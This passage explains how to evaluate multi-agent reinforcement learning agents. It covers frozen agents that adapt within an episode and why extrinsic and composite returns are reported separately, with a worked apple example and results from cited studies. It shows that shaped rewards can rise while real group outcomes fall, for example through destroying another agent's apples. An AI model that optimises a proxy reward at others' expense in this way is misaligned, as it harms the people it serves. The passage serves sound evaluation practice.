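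An agent with frozen weights can still change its behaviour. If its policy takes recent rewards as an input, withdrawing an incentive changes that input and may change how the agent acts at once. A policy with a memory can also adapt to its partner within an episode. In an experiment in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), an agent had learned to do this by playing against a varied pool of simple agents. A new agent then exploited this to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. Anyone testing a frozen agent therefore needs to know what it observes and remembers, and should compare it with a copy that is still learning.

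### Keeping separate scores

These experiments also need a measure of success that does not depend on the added term. An agent's composite return measures how well it has learned to obtain the reward its designer gave it, but this return can rise while the group's real outcome gets worse. Suppose two agents have collected 10 and 4 apples, and the poorer one can destroy 6 of the richer one's apples. Both have inequity aversion with α = β = 0.75, applied once to their final totals.

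| | Apples | Total apples | Composite returns | Total composite return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10 and 4 | 14 | 5.5 and −0.5 | 5 |
| After | 4 and 4 | 8 | 4 and 4 | 8 |

The poorer agent's composite return rises from −0.5 to 4 and the group's from 5 to 8, although the group has lost almost half its apples. A chart of composite returns would show this as progress. Composite returns are not comparable between methods either, because altruistic agents that cooperate are trained on higher returns than selfish agents that cooperate and earn the same real payoffs.

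Researchers should therefore report extrinsic returns to measure what happened in the game, and composite returns to check whether the agents learned to increase the rewards they were trained on. If composite returns rise while extrinsic returns fall, the added reward term is encouraging the wrong behaviour. If both stay low, the agents may not have learned to respond to the term.

When the added reward is a real payment, the amount paid should be reported separately from the players' returns. Baumann and colleagues report that the two players in the Prisoner's Dilemma ended with a combined extrinsic reward of 5.975 out of a possible 6, and that the planner's added rewards and punishments averaged 0.77 per round. Including these payments in the players' returns would have made the planner look productive just for handing out reward. Even extrinsic returns can mislead if the game's own rewards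 change during training, because a larger reward per apple can raise returns when the agents collect no more apples. For this reason, Altmann and colleagues measured cooperation by what the agents did, such as how often they picked up coins of their own colour.

How reward is divided between agents and how results vary across training runs matter as much as the totals and averages. When Baumann and colleagues switched off the planner in Chicken, mutual cooperation fell by nearly half, to an average of 53.8 per cent, but the players' combined reward fell only from 5.995 to 5.728. The drop was small because a lone defector and its victim still get 5.5 between them, 3.5 for the defector and 2 for the victim. The cooperation rate also had a standard deviation of 29.4 percentage points across the ten runs, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular pair of players did.
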